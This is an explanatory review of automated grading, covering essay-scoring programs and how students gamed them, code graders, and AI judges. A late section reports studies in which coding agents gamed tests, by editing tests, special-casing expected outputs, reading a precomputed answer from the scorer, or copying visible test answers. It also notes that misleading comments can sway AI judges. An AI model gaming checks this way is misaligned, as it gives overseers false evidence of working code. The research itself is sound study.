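The best-known comparison came from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported on nine vendors' programs, using 22,029 student responses to eight questions from state tests. The vendors trained their programs on 60% of the responses and the scores human graders gave them. The final comparison used 4,343 responses that were not in the training set.

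Shermis and Hamner concluded that the programs produced scores similar to human ones, and a university press release announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy". *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), a reissue of a 2013 article, uses their own tables to dispute these claims. The quadratic weighted kappas were as follows, with two rows for question 2 because graders gave it two separate scores.

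| Question | Score the programs had to match | Human with human | Median program with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two humans combined | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First human | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First human | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of two humans | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of two humans | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of two humans | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of two humans | 0.74 | 0.76 |
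| 7 | Two humans combined | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Two humans combined, with some adjudication | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The median program has the higher figure in five of the nine rows, but the two columns measure different things. Shermis and Hamner compared each human with the other human, and each program with a "resolved" score derived from both humans' scores. On questions 3 to 6, the resolved score was the higher of the two human scores. A program could learn from the training essays to give higher scores, while the human graders gave the scores they thought right. Shermis has since disputed how much this mattered.

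The combined scores on questions 1, 7 and 8 also helped the programs, because adding two humans' scores partly cancels out their random errors. If every pair of humans correlates at r, a third human's scores should correlate with the sum of the other two at r × √(2 ÷ (1 + r)). The two humans' scores correlated at 0.73, 0.72 and 0.61 on these questions, so a third human should have reached about 0.79, 0.78 and 0.68. The median programs reached 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, which is about as well as another person would have done, so their apparent lead over the human graders mostly disappears.

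Question 2 allows the most direct comparison because the second human and the programs had to match the same person's scores. The second human beat all nine programs on both sets of scores. But this is only one question, and the vendors' conditions for taking part ruled out statistical tests of the differences.

Perelman puts more emphasis on exact agreement, where humans did much better than the programs. On question 1, two humans gave the same score 64% of the time, while the median program matched the resolved score, which combines the two human scores, 44% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the programs because each human chose from six possible scores, while the resolved score had eleven possible values, which makes an exact match harder.

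A more basic problem is that much of the material did not test writing. Graders scored answers to questions 3 to 6 only on whether students had understood a text. One of these questions asked about the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and graders had a list of obstacles to look for. Perelman, who had last taken a programming class in 1967, thought he could write a program to do this by searching for key words. The organisers had also removed all the paragraph breaks, so paragraphing could not affect the programs' scores.

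### How much of the agreement was length?

Attali and Burstein acknowledge that a program that scores essays by length alone can agree with human graders almost as well as human graders agree with each other, and that such a program is clearly not valid.

A scoring program can depend on essay length even when its formula leaves length out. Powers and colleagues noted in 2000 that e-rater did not use the number of words as a feature. Yet Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, found that the 1999 version explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length alone could predict. They studied essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. A program that counts features such as subordinate clauses can pick up length indirectly, since a longer essay has room for more of them. The 2001 version depended less on length and did significantly better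 because it made more use of topic content and varied vocabulary.

Perelman argues that short, timed tests create much of the link between length and score. He combined data from several sources and found that length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write. The figure fell to about 20% when they had an hour and to 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In one study of untimed psychology essays, length accounted for only 1.7%.

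This pattern is suggestive, but the studies differed in more than time. For example, the psychology essays had a limit of 1,250 words, and if most students write close to the limit, length varies too little to predict scores. A strong correlation also doesn't show that graders reward length, since better writers may write more in 25 minutes.

### Comparing scores with other evidence of writing skill

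Powers and colleagues tried to get around this problem by comparing both kinds of score with evidence from outside the test. They had GRE essays from students at 26 colleges and universities, along with samples of the students' coursework, their grades and their own accounts of their writing. Their main analysis used about 900 students who had each written two essays of different types. The correlations with some of the outside measures were:

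| Outside measure | One human | Two humans | e-rater | One human and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Coursework, graded by professors | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

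Scores from two human graders correlated more strongly than e-rater's with eight of the nine outside measures in the study. The exception was accomplishments, which hardly correlated with anything. All the correlations are low, partly because the outside measures are unreliable. For example, two pieces of coursework by the same student correlated only 0.40 with each other.

The largest gap, 0.38 for the humans against 0.24 for e-rater, probably overstates the humans' advantage. Trained essay readers graded both the test essays and the coursework, so any shared taste would raise the human correlation, as Campbell and Fiske's distinction between traits and methods would predict. When professors' grades for the same coursework were used instead, the gap was only 0.04. E-rater was also at a disadvantage because the study had at most 149 training essays per question, while ETS normally used at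 least 250. Still, the humans also predicted course grades better, and shared taste among trained readers is less likely to explain that.

A program can outperform human graders when the construct is knowledge of a topic rather than writing ability. Powers and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Landauer and colleagues compared essay scores with a short-answer test of how well students understood the topic. The human scores correlated 0.70 with the test, while scores from latent semantic analysis correlated 0.81. A student's choice of words may reveal more about whether they know a subject than about whether they can write.

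### The case for measuring fluency

Deane (2013) gives the best defence of these programs, and he claims less for them than Page did. In *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views*, he accepts that they mainly measure text production, meaning how fluently and accurately a student gets words onto the page. But he argues that fluency supports higher skills, because a fluent writer can give more attention to the argument and the reader than a student who struggles to spell words and finish sentences. A measure of fluency should therefore help identify students who are in a position to argue well, even though the program can't judge the argument.

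Deane's account would explain why the programs agree with humans who are grading something broader. It also fits Perelman's data on time limits, because fluency should matter most when students have only 25 minutes. Perelman would reply that a test of hurried writing is a poor test of writing. He and Deane disagree mainly about whether the programs measure something worth measuring.

The 1997 study of prospective teachers slightly supports Deane. The program's scores correlated a little better than the human scores with a test of editing and spotting errors (0.47 against 0.45) and a little worse with a reading test (0.39 against 0.43).

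However, predicting a skill is different from measuring it. Barkaoui and Woodworth, drawing on Deane, note that the programs don't assess whether the content means anything, how good the argument is or whether the writing is rhetorically effective. In Messick's terms, this is construct underrepresentation. It may be tolerable if a college only wants to know which students need help with basic writing, but it is a serious fault if a teacher wants to know whether a particular student can build an argument, because some students who write fluently can't build one.

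One response was to keep a human involved. The GMAT, a test for business school applicants, replaced one of its two human graders with e-rater. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Essays get the electronic red pen* (1999), a grade stood if the two agreed, and another human decided if they did not. The test's owner justified the change by pointing out that the program and a human agreed as often as two humans did. Perelman (2017) notes in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* that the GRE later also paired e-rater with a human.

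Powers and colleagues found that adding e-rater to one human grader predicted grades in writing courses nearly as well as adding a second human (correlations of 0.33 and 0.34). The second human helped more in predicting trained readers' judgments of coursework quality, raising the correlation from 0.31 to 0.38, while e-rater raised it to 0.33. Under the GMAT's rule, a human who recognized that a long essay was empty could disagree with the program, and the essay would go to another person. But if the length impressed the human too, the two would agree and the grade would stand.

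## What happened when people wrote for the essay-scoring program?

The students whose essays Page and his successors used were mostly trying to write well, not to raise a formula's score. Page could treat uncommon words as a sign of apt word choice because students with a good command of English tend to know more of them. But a student can memorise a list of uncommon words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares relying on such a sign to judging how well read people are by the size of their libraries, which stops working if they buy books by the foot.

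Researchers and critics have tried to fool the programs to find out what they would accept, and some students have done it to get higher marks. The tests by researchers and critics are much better documented, but they can't show how often students try to fool the programs.

### Experts try to mislead e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and computing to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Human readers graded the same essays. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, the human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within a point of the readers only 65% of the time. Random scores would be within a point of the readers' scores 44% of the time.

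The specialists found it easier to raise scores than to lower them. Some essays got the top score of 6 by repeating whole paragraphs. Others used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse. E-rater gave too little credit to essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

E-rater's agreement with human graders therefore depended on what the writers were trying to do. The 65% figure doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary essays, because these writers were trying to make it disagree with human graders, and most students know far less about how such programs work. Powers and colleagues concluded only that e-rater may score essays inaccurately if it is the only grader in a high-stakes test.

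In *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, McGee tested the developer's claim that its program measured factual knowledge. He edited sample essays from the program's demonstration website and resubmitted them. An essay about the heart received the same score after he reversed the order of its thirteen sentences. An essay about the Great Depression also kept its score after he reversed its facts, so that the stock market crashed in 1938 and Roosevelt tried to "diminish opportunity in business for the independent man".

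Both results make sense because the program relies on latent semantic analysis, which ignores word order and probably gives "expand" and "diminish" similar values. McGee then scrambled a psychology answer until it was mostly nonsense. Its content score fell from 7 to 6, but its mechanics score rose from 6 to 7, and the overall score stayed the same. He tried only three essays, so we can't tell how often the program made such mistakes, but even one refutes the claim that the program checked facts.

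McGee reports that ETS representatives defended their own program by arguing that a fair test should use only "good faith" essays, the kind real students would submit. That rule is reasonable for estimating how accurately a program grades ordinary essays, but it excludes essays that students might write once they learned what the program rewards. The Great Depression essay would still be a fair test under this rule, since a student can be sincerely wrong about Roosevelt.

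### Nonsense with top marks

Defenders also argued that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates tested this claim by building a program less intelligent than any student, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL). A user enters up to three keywords, and BABEL produces an essay of fairly grammatical sentences that contain many rare words and mean nothing. A typical sentence is "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The group designed BABEL largely around the features ETS had published for e-rater and finished it in only four weekly meetings.

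Perelman submitted BABEL's essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater to score them. Of the 38 essays that received scores, 16 got a 6 and none got less than a 4. *BABEL Generator* lists the length and score of each one. Grouping them by length gives the following pattern.

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
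| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Perelman made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. None of the essays had any meaning, so the longer ones can't have scored higher for better content. The essays answered several questions, so length was not the only thing that varied, but the pattern is hard to explain without length. Another essay, of 1,071 words, got a 0 and a warning that it was too long for the program to score accurately.

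BABEL showed that e-rater could give top marks to a meaningless essay. That doesn't mean a student could get top marks on the GRE this way, because a human also graded each exam essay and would have noticed.

A smaller change had less effect on scores. Also in 2014, Isaac Bejar and colleagues at ETS took real GRE essays and replaced up to 5% of the words with longer, rarer synonyms, as a student might from a memorised list. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, according to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

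He is right that a determined student could replace more words than that. But the ETS experiment is much closer than BABEL to what a student might do in an exam, and it raised scores only modestly. It also didn't test padding, which seems to have helped BABEL's scores most. Neither experiment measured how much a student would gain by replacing a fifth of the words in a real essay and adding 300 more.

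The results would probably depend on the program. Cahill and colleagues describe another 2014 study, by Higgins and Heilman, of three open-source programs that score short answers. Higgins and Heilman tested whether they could raise scores by adding length, repeating words from the question or inserting general academic vocabulary. Some of these tricks had large effects, but the programs varied greatly in how easy they were to fool, and knowing a program's design was not enough to estimate this.

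### Flags for strange essays

ETS responded to such findings mainly by adding flags, which warn that e-rater's score for an essay may be unreliable. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in *Stumping e-rater* that because of their earlier study, later versions of e-rater flagged repetitive essays and sent them directly to human graders. Other flags mark essays that are off topic, copy the question or are unusually short or long. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* that some flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and humans were likely to score differently.

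Cahill and colleagues generated over 100,000 BABEL essays in response to 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its existing flags caught none of them. A 2016 version added a measure of coherence and gave many of the essays lower scores, but still much higher than they deserved. For one task, in which students compare two sources, the scores did not change.

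Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to separate BABEL essays from real ones. The classifier used the same features that e-rater used for scoring and made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays.

The same features could earn an essay a 5 and also show that it was nonsense because e-rater and the classifier used them differently. E-rater's formula gives credit for rare words even when an essay has more of them than any student would use. The classifier learned what real essays look like, and BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its values for word rarity did not overlap with those of real essays.

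The new flag also caused few false alarms. Cahill and colleagues ran it on about 435,000 essays from real exams, and it flagged fewer than 100. Human graders had given all but one of those a score of 1 or lower, or had judged them impossible to score.

Perelman calls the flag "a solution in search of a problem", because no student could run BABEL during an exam. He built BABEL to show what e-rater rewards. Flagging its essays stops the demonstration from working, but students can still raise their scores by writing longer essays and memorising rare words. He doubts that e-rater would catch a student who pads an ordinary essay with pairs of synonyms such as "undoubtedly and indubitably".

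Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They write that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to identify, and they want e-rater to measure more of what makes writing good. But they doubt that such essays would fool e-rater as well as BABEL's did, citing the experiment with synonyms. Perelman seems right that the flag leaves the incentive in place. How much this matters depends on how large the incentive is and whether students act on it, and we can't learn that from BABEL or the flag.

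### Pupils find the keywords

Some pupils acted on such an incentive in 2020, although the grader was much simpler than e-rater. Six months into the Covid pandemic, more than 20,000 American schools were using the online learning platform Edgenuity, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. The platform graded short answers automatically, and twelve-year-old Lazare Simmons got 50% on his first history homework.

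His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, looked at the correct answers that Edgenuity revealed afterwards and guessed that the program was searching for keywords. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) reports that her son then answered each question with two long sentences followed by a list of any words that seemed relevant. She said this earned him 100% on every assignment.

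Edgenuity's website confirmed most of her guess. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* reports that an answer graded by keywords earned 100% if it contained at least one of them and 0% if it contained none. A longer list only raised the chance that one word would match. The rule was also unfair to honest pupils, who would get nothing if they understood the question but used none of the keywords. Messick would have said the rule created irrelevant difficulty for those pupils and irrelevant easiness for the ones who submitted lists.

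Other pupils told reporters they used keywords when they were "completely clueless", or that they could usually look up the right keywords online. Some found that copying the question into the answer box also earned full marks.

This is very good evidence of deliberate gaming, because the pupils explained what they were doing and the company's own rule explains why it worked. But the accounts come from a few pupils who spoke to journalists or whose parents did, so we can't infer much about how common the practice was. Short answers were only a small part of the work. Teachers could review the grades, but pupils said the teachers didn't seem to do so.

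### Memorised passages in high-stakes exams

Deliberate gaming is harder to establish in exams such as the GRE, where examinees have good reason not to talk about it. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that e-rater and human graders gave most groups of GRE examinees almost identical average scores. The notable exception was examinees from mainland China. On one of the two GRE essays, e-rater scored them more than half a point higher than humans did, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations.

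Perelman quotes a possible explanation for this gap from the ETS researchers' 2012 article. Coaching schools in mainland China taught students to memorise large chunks of text and reproduce them in the exam. Human graders might mark such an essay down for being somewhat off topic, while e-rater would reward its correct grammar and clear structure.

E-rater's scores can differ from human graders' scores for reasons other than gaming. E-rater also gave African American examinees lower scores than human graders did, which gaming would not explain because its purpose is to raise scores. Perelman suggests that the gap for Mandarin speakers may partly reflect e-rater's failure to detect about half of all errors with articles such as "a" and "the". However, Bridgeman and colleagues found no such gap for Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin. That counts against the grammar explanation and fits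 one based on local coaching schools.

The evidence about Taiwan is not entirely consistent, though. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater gave inflated TOEFL scores to examinees from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea as well as mainland China.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, had human graders examine essays to find out why human and e-rater scores differed. A teacher's blog post, TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, quotes their findings at length. In essays from China, the graders often saw "shell text", generic sentences that would fit almost any topic. They had been taught to treat it neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater had no equivalent instruction and "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of it. This makes the coaching explanation more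 plausible, but it remains a hypothesis about why the two averages differ.

An earlier ETS study, *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, found no evidence that shell text had affected GRE essay scores. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) developed a program to detect shell text, ran it on more than 200,000 essays, and had graders rescore a selection of them. But the original scores probably came mainly from humans, because the GRE used e-rater as a check at the time. If so, the result suggests that shell text did not affect how humans scored the essays, and it provides little evidence about e-rater.

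Coaching schools teach students to memorise text. Kim (2021), in *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, interviewed four Korean students who had prepared for the TOEFL. According to a summary of the study in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style*, their tutors supplied templates of 300 to 350 words, and students added only 20 or 30 words about the topic. The students said the method worked. University of Hawaii's *Ph.D. Student Jieun Kim* describes a separate study of ten recorded lectures from two Korean schools, whose combined revenue exceeded $150 million in 2019.

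However, these students may not have been writing for a computer. The TOEFL also had human graders, and coached students were using similar tricks on humans long before e-rater existed. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. Templates alone are therefore weak evidence that students write for the program, though they are good evidence that students write for the test.

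How much a writer can gain by inflating e-rater's score also depends on how the exam combines its scores. If e-rater serves only as a check, the human's score counts, and another human scores the essay when the two scores differ widely. A template that raises only e-rater's score then has no direct benefit. If the exam averages the two scores, the same template can raise the final score.

The TOEFL averaged the human score with e-rater's. Under ETS rules quoted in TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a second human graded an essay only if the first human and e-rater differed by at least 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If a human gave an essay 3.0 and e-rater gave it 4.4, the average would be 3.7 and no second human would grade it. Bridgeman and colleagues thought their findings supported using e-rater on the GRE to check human scores instead of averaging the two. But by 2020, the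 GRE averaged the two scores when they closely agreed, according to an ETS page quoted by Perelman.

### Templates that change with the detector

The Pearson Test of English (PTE), which relies mainly on AI for scoring, provides better evidence of people writing for a program. Examinees can find PTE essay templates all over the internet. One begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge" and continues for a whole essay, with a few blanks for the topic.

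*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson tries to detect templated responses. Its program compares each response with a list of known templates and with the question, allowing for small changes in wording. It then counts the words that match neither, and a classifier uses these counts to decide whether the response relies heavily on a template.

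Samant and colleagues trained the classifier on 213 responses and tested it on another 106. Experts had judged that 55 of the test responses relied heavily on templates. The classifier caught 32 of these, or 58%, and did not flag any of the other 51. Pearson favours settings that miss some templates, to reduce the risk of penalising people who wrote their own essays.

People also find templates hard to recognise. Two raters who separately judged 4,000 responses agreed only 77% of the time on whether a response contained templated text (kappa = 0.45). Raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt when they first saw it, and became suspicious only after seeing nearly identical sentences in other people's responses. Adding a human grader may therefore protect less against fluent memorised essays than against BABEL essays.

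After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of responses it flagged steadily fell. Samant and colleagues suspected that examinees had switched to new templates, and they confirmed this by reading recent responses and following social media, where people said that the "algorithm had changed". Each time Pearson updated the detector, it caught more templates until examinees switched again.

Examinees changed their templates when the program changed, which is the strongest evidence of deliberate gaming in a high-stakes exam. A student who had memorised a template just to cope with nerves would have less reason to replace it after an update. But Samant and colleagues don't report how many points a template was worth, and they withheld the detection rates to protect Pearson's proprietary information.

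It also shows why a falling number of flags is hard to interpret. NEAS, an Australian body that accredits English-language schools, published slides about the PTE that present a decline in flagged tests as a sign that examinees were behaving better. Samant and colleagues found that a decline can also mean the detector is out of date.

More encouragingly, they found that online advice videos increasingly warn examinees that a template isn't enough. Examinees are told they must also write about the question, fill the blanks with more than single words, and avoid mistakes in the text they add. This coaching could raise scores partly by improving students' English, which is what a test should reward.

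### Bringing back human graders

Pearson has also given people a larger part in scoring the PTE. It announced that from August 2025, human experts would work alongside AI to detect copied or unoriginal responses, although AI would still do most of the scoring. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* explains that human experts grade the content of some responses on the same rating scales as the AI.

According to TOEFL Resources' *The PTE Now Has Human Raters*, people now check the content of every response to two speaking tasks, in which examinees describe an image or retell a lecture. People previously saw only the responses that the scoring program flagged as anomalous, so a response built on a template could escape review if the program didn't flag it. AI still grades features such as pronunciation.

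Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, doesn't allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark, a rule it restates in *Principles of AI use in marking*. ETS has a similar policy for its own exams. The Hechinger Report noted in 2024 that, according to ETS's website, the company used e-rater as the sole scorer only for practice tests, where Perelman's nonsense essays had received 6s.

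## What do graders of program code measure, and how are they fooled?

Code looks easier to grade than an essay because a computer can run it, whereas an essay-scoring program can't test whether an argument works. If an exercise asks for a program that sorts names, the grader can run the program on some names and check that it returns them in order.

Jack Hollingsworth built such a grader at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute several years before Page graded his first essay. *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021), a blog post about Hollingsworth's 1960 article, explains that the grader loaded a student's program from punched cards, set up the input data, ran the program and compared the output with an expected value. If they didn't match, it punched a card reporting the error. The grader used about an eighth as much computer time as letting students run their own programs, which made it possible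 to teach a class of 80.

The construct is correctness, meaning that the program does what the exercise asks on every valid input. The proxy is the program's output on the few inputs the grader tries. The easiest way to raise the score is to write a program that works only on those inputs.

### Stored answers

Suppose an exercise asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The grader tries 1996, 1999, 2000 and 2023, and students can see these tests. A student who hasn't worked out the rule could submit this:

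```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (1996, 2000)
```

A second student makes an honest attempt but forgets the special rule for century years, and submits a function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4.

| Year | Correct answer | Stored answers | Divisible by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (visible test) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1999 (visible test) | No | No | No |
| 2000 (visible test) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
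| 2023 (visible test) | No | No | No |
| 2024 (new input) | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 1900 (new input) | No | No | **Yes** |

Both functions pass every visible test. Testing 2024 would expose only the first function, which answers "no" for any year it hasn't stored. That answer happens to be right for 1900, so testing 1900 would expose only the second function, which leaves out a rule.

Teachers learned early to withhold some test inputs from students. In 1965, Forsythe and Wirth described a grader that supplied random test data. *An automatic grading scheme for simple programming exercises* (Hext and Winings, 1969) describes a system that let students test programs on their own data but supplied its own data for the final run.

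Random inputs catch stored answers much more reliably than they catch honest mistakes. If the grader draws ten years at random from 1801 to 2200, it has about a 93% chance of catching the stored answers, which are wrong for 95 of those 400 years. The function that omits the century rule is wrong only for 1900, 2100 and 2200, so the grader has about a 7% chance of catching it. To catch it reliably, whoever writes the tests has to think of including century years.

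### Comments, coverage and expert grades

A program can be correct and still be unreadable. Rees (1982) scored the style of students' Pascal programs from measurements such as line length, amount of commenting and indentation, and variable name length. These measurements are proxies for the construct of readability, like Page's proxes for good writing. A student can raise such a score by adding comments that explain nothing and giving variables longer names.

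Web-CAT, a system Stephen Edwards described in 2003, grades how well students test their own programs. Students submit tests along with their code, and the score is the product of three percentages: the share of the student's tests that a reference solution passes, the share that the student's own program passes, and the share of the code that the tests run. The last, called coverage, is a proxy for thoroughness, but a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. The student who forgot about centuries could get 100% on all three with a single test, that 1996 is a leap year, because both programs would pass it and it would run every line of a one-line function.

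Edwards and Shams (2014) measured this gap in a real class, using 101 students' programs for a data-structures assignment. Coverage counted towards the grade, and the students' tests averaged about 95% coverage. Yet the average student's tests could detect only about 14% of the bugs present across the class's programs. Most students had tested ordinary, expected uses rather than looking for bugs, which is weak testing but isn't evidence that they were gaming the score.

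Coverage can mislead in the same way when AI writes the tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found that AI agents' tests generally had higher coverage than human-written ones and also caught more of the faults researchers had planted in the code. But some of the agents' tests still passed after researchers replaced the function under test with an empty stub. Such tests count toward coverage without checking what the function does.

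Tests also give little credit to a program with sound logic and one small mistake. Srikant and Aggarwal (2014) trained a model on experts' grades to estimate how close a program's logic was to a correct solution. The model used features such as a program's loops, conditions and expressions, and how they depended on one another. It predicted the experts' grades much better than the number of tests passed did. The construct is programming skill as experts judge it, and the proxy is resemblance to programs that experts graded highly. A job applicant could try to raise the score by including the expected loops and conditions without making them work, but would need to know roughly what a solution looks like, which is part of the skill.

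### Agents that write for the tests

AI developers rely heavily on tests to grade coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks, consists of real problems from open-source projects, and its tests come from the changes that fixed those problems.

If a solution passes, it can be hard to tell whether the agent solved the problem or took a shortcut. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering tests to contradict the written task. In the leap-year exercise, this would mean adding a test that expects 1999 to be a leap year. They told agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by disobeying.

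GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of similarly altered programming-contest problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests. On these SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, as in the example of the stored leap years. This is called special-casing.

These figures come from tasks that honest work can't pass, and most real tasks aren't like that. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when it was told to stop and report any faulty test. The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and also to "pass all tests", so an agent that special-cased the tests had some excuse.

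Rates on ordinary tasks can be much lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, where it could see the entire scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. The program found that answer and returned it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this approach followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

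An agent can also copy answers that a user has left where it can read them. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to write a program that learned to classify people from census data. The agents could see 200 test examples with their answers, while another 200 were hidden. After each round, the agent received its score on the visible examples and a request to improve it. In all ten runs, the visible score reached 100%, while accuracy on the hidden examples averaged about 81%. In a larger experiment with 13 agents and 34 tasks, 403 of 1,326 runs exploited the visible answers, mostly by copying them or training on them.

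More capable agents did this more often in that experiment, with a rank correlation of up to 0.77 between capability and exploitation. But Zhong and colleagues found that newer, more capable Claude models took fewer shortcuts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Passing the tests without finishing the job

Hiding the tests makes special-casing very difficult, but hidden tests can still cover too little. For *Research Update* (2025), METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to add to the project. One of the four didn't do its main job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or incorrect documentation. The reviewers estimated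 that fixing each passing solution would take 26 minutes on average.

A sample of four is very small, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR addressed both problems in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) and 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. Nobody told them which were which.

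The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they are an imperfect standard too. METR adjusted for this by reporting the agents' results as a percentage of the human rate. After this adjustment, it still concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors normally can.

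Some of these rejections were for poor style, which the tests were not meant to measure. A clumsy but working patch should pass if the construct is "fixes the reported problem", but the tests leave out much of the construct if it is "ready to use". Maintainers also rejected patches that failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which are correctness failures under either definition.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked only for solutions that broke a requirement of the task. An AI agent examined each passing solution and wrote new tests for requirements it might violate. The agent kept a new test only if the reference solution passed it, and a second agent checked that the task required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) were wrong.

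| Set of tasks | Passing solutions | Share that broke a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon introduced new tests designed to avoid the weaknesses of older ones, yet these two sets had the highest rates.

The failures include both faults from the leap-year example. One resembles the stored answers. The tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and a solution passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable. Another resembles the forgotten century rule. The solution handled ordinary lists correctly but failed when a user assigned a list to its own reverse, a case the tests did not cover.

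The 34.4% figure is uncertain. When Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of their method on three of the sets, it rejected 1,863 solutions, about half of which the full method had accepted. They attribute the disagreement mainly to task descriptions that don't make clear what a solution must do.

Tests can also fail correct work. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests are too weak to catch incorrect work, while others require details that the task never mentions, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Messick would have called the second flaw irrelevant difficulty. These two flaws can bias an agent's pass rate in opposite directions, but the errors needn't cancel out.

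### Judges that read code without running it

When no tests exist, developers can ask an AI judge to read the code and decide whether it is correct. A judge might notice the missing century rule even if nobody thought to try 1900. But comments and variable names can affect a judge, even though they don't change a program's output. Adding the comment "correct code" to the student's function could sway a judge, but the function would still give the wrong answer for 1900. A weak set of tests suffers from construct underrepresentation, while a judge that responds to the comment introduces construct-irrelevant variance.

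Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They collected 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They changed the solutions in six ways that did not affect the programs' behaviour. GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs changed as follows.

| Change to the program | Correct programs judged correct | Incorrect programs judged correct |
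|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
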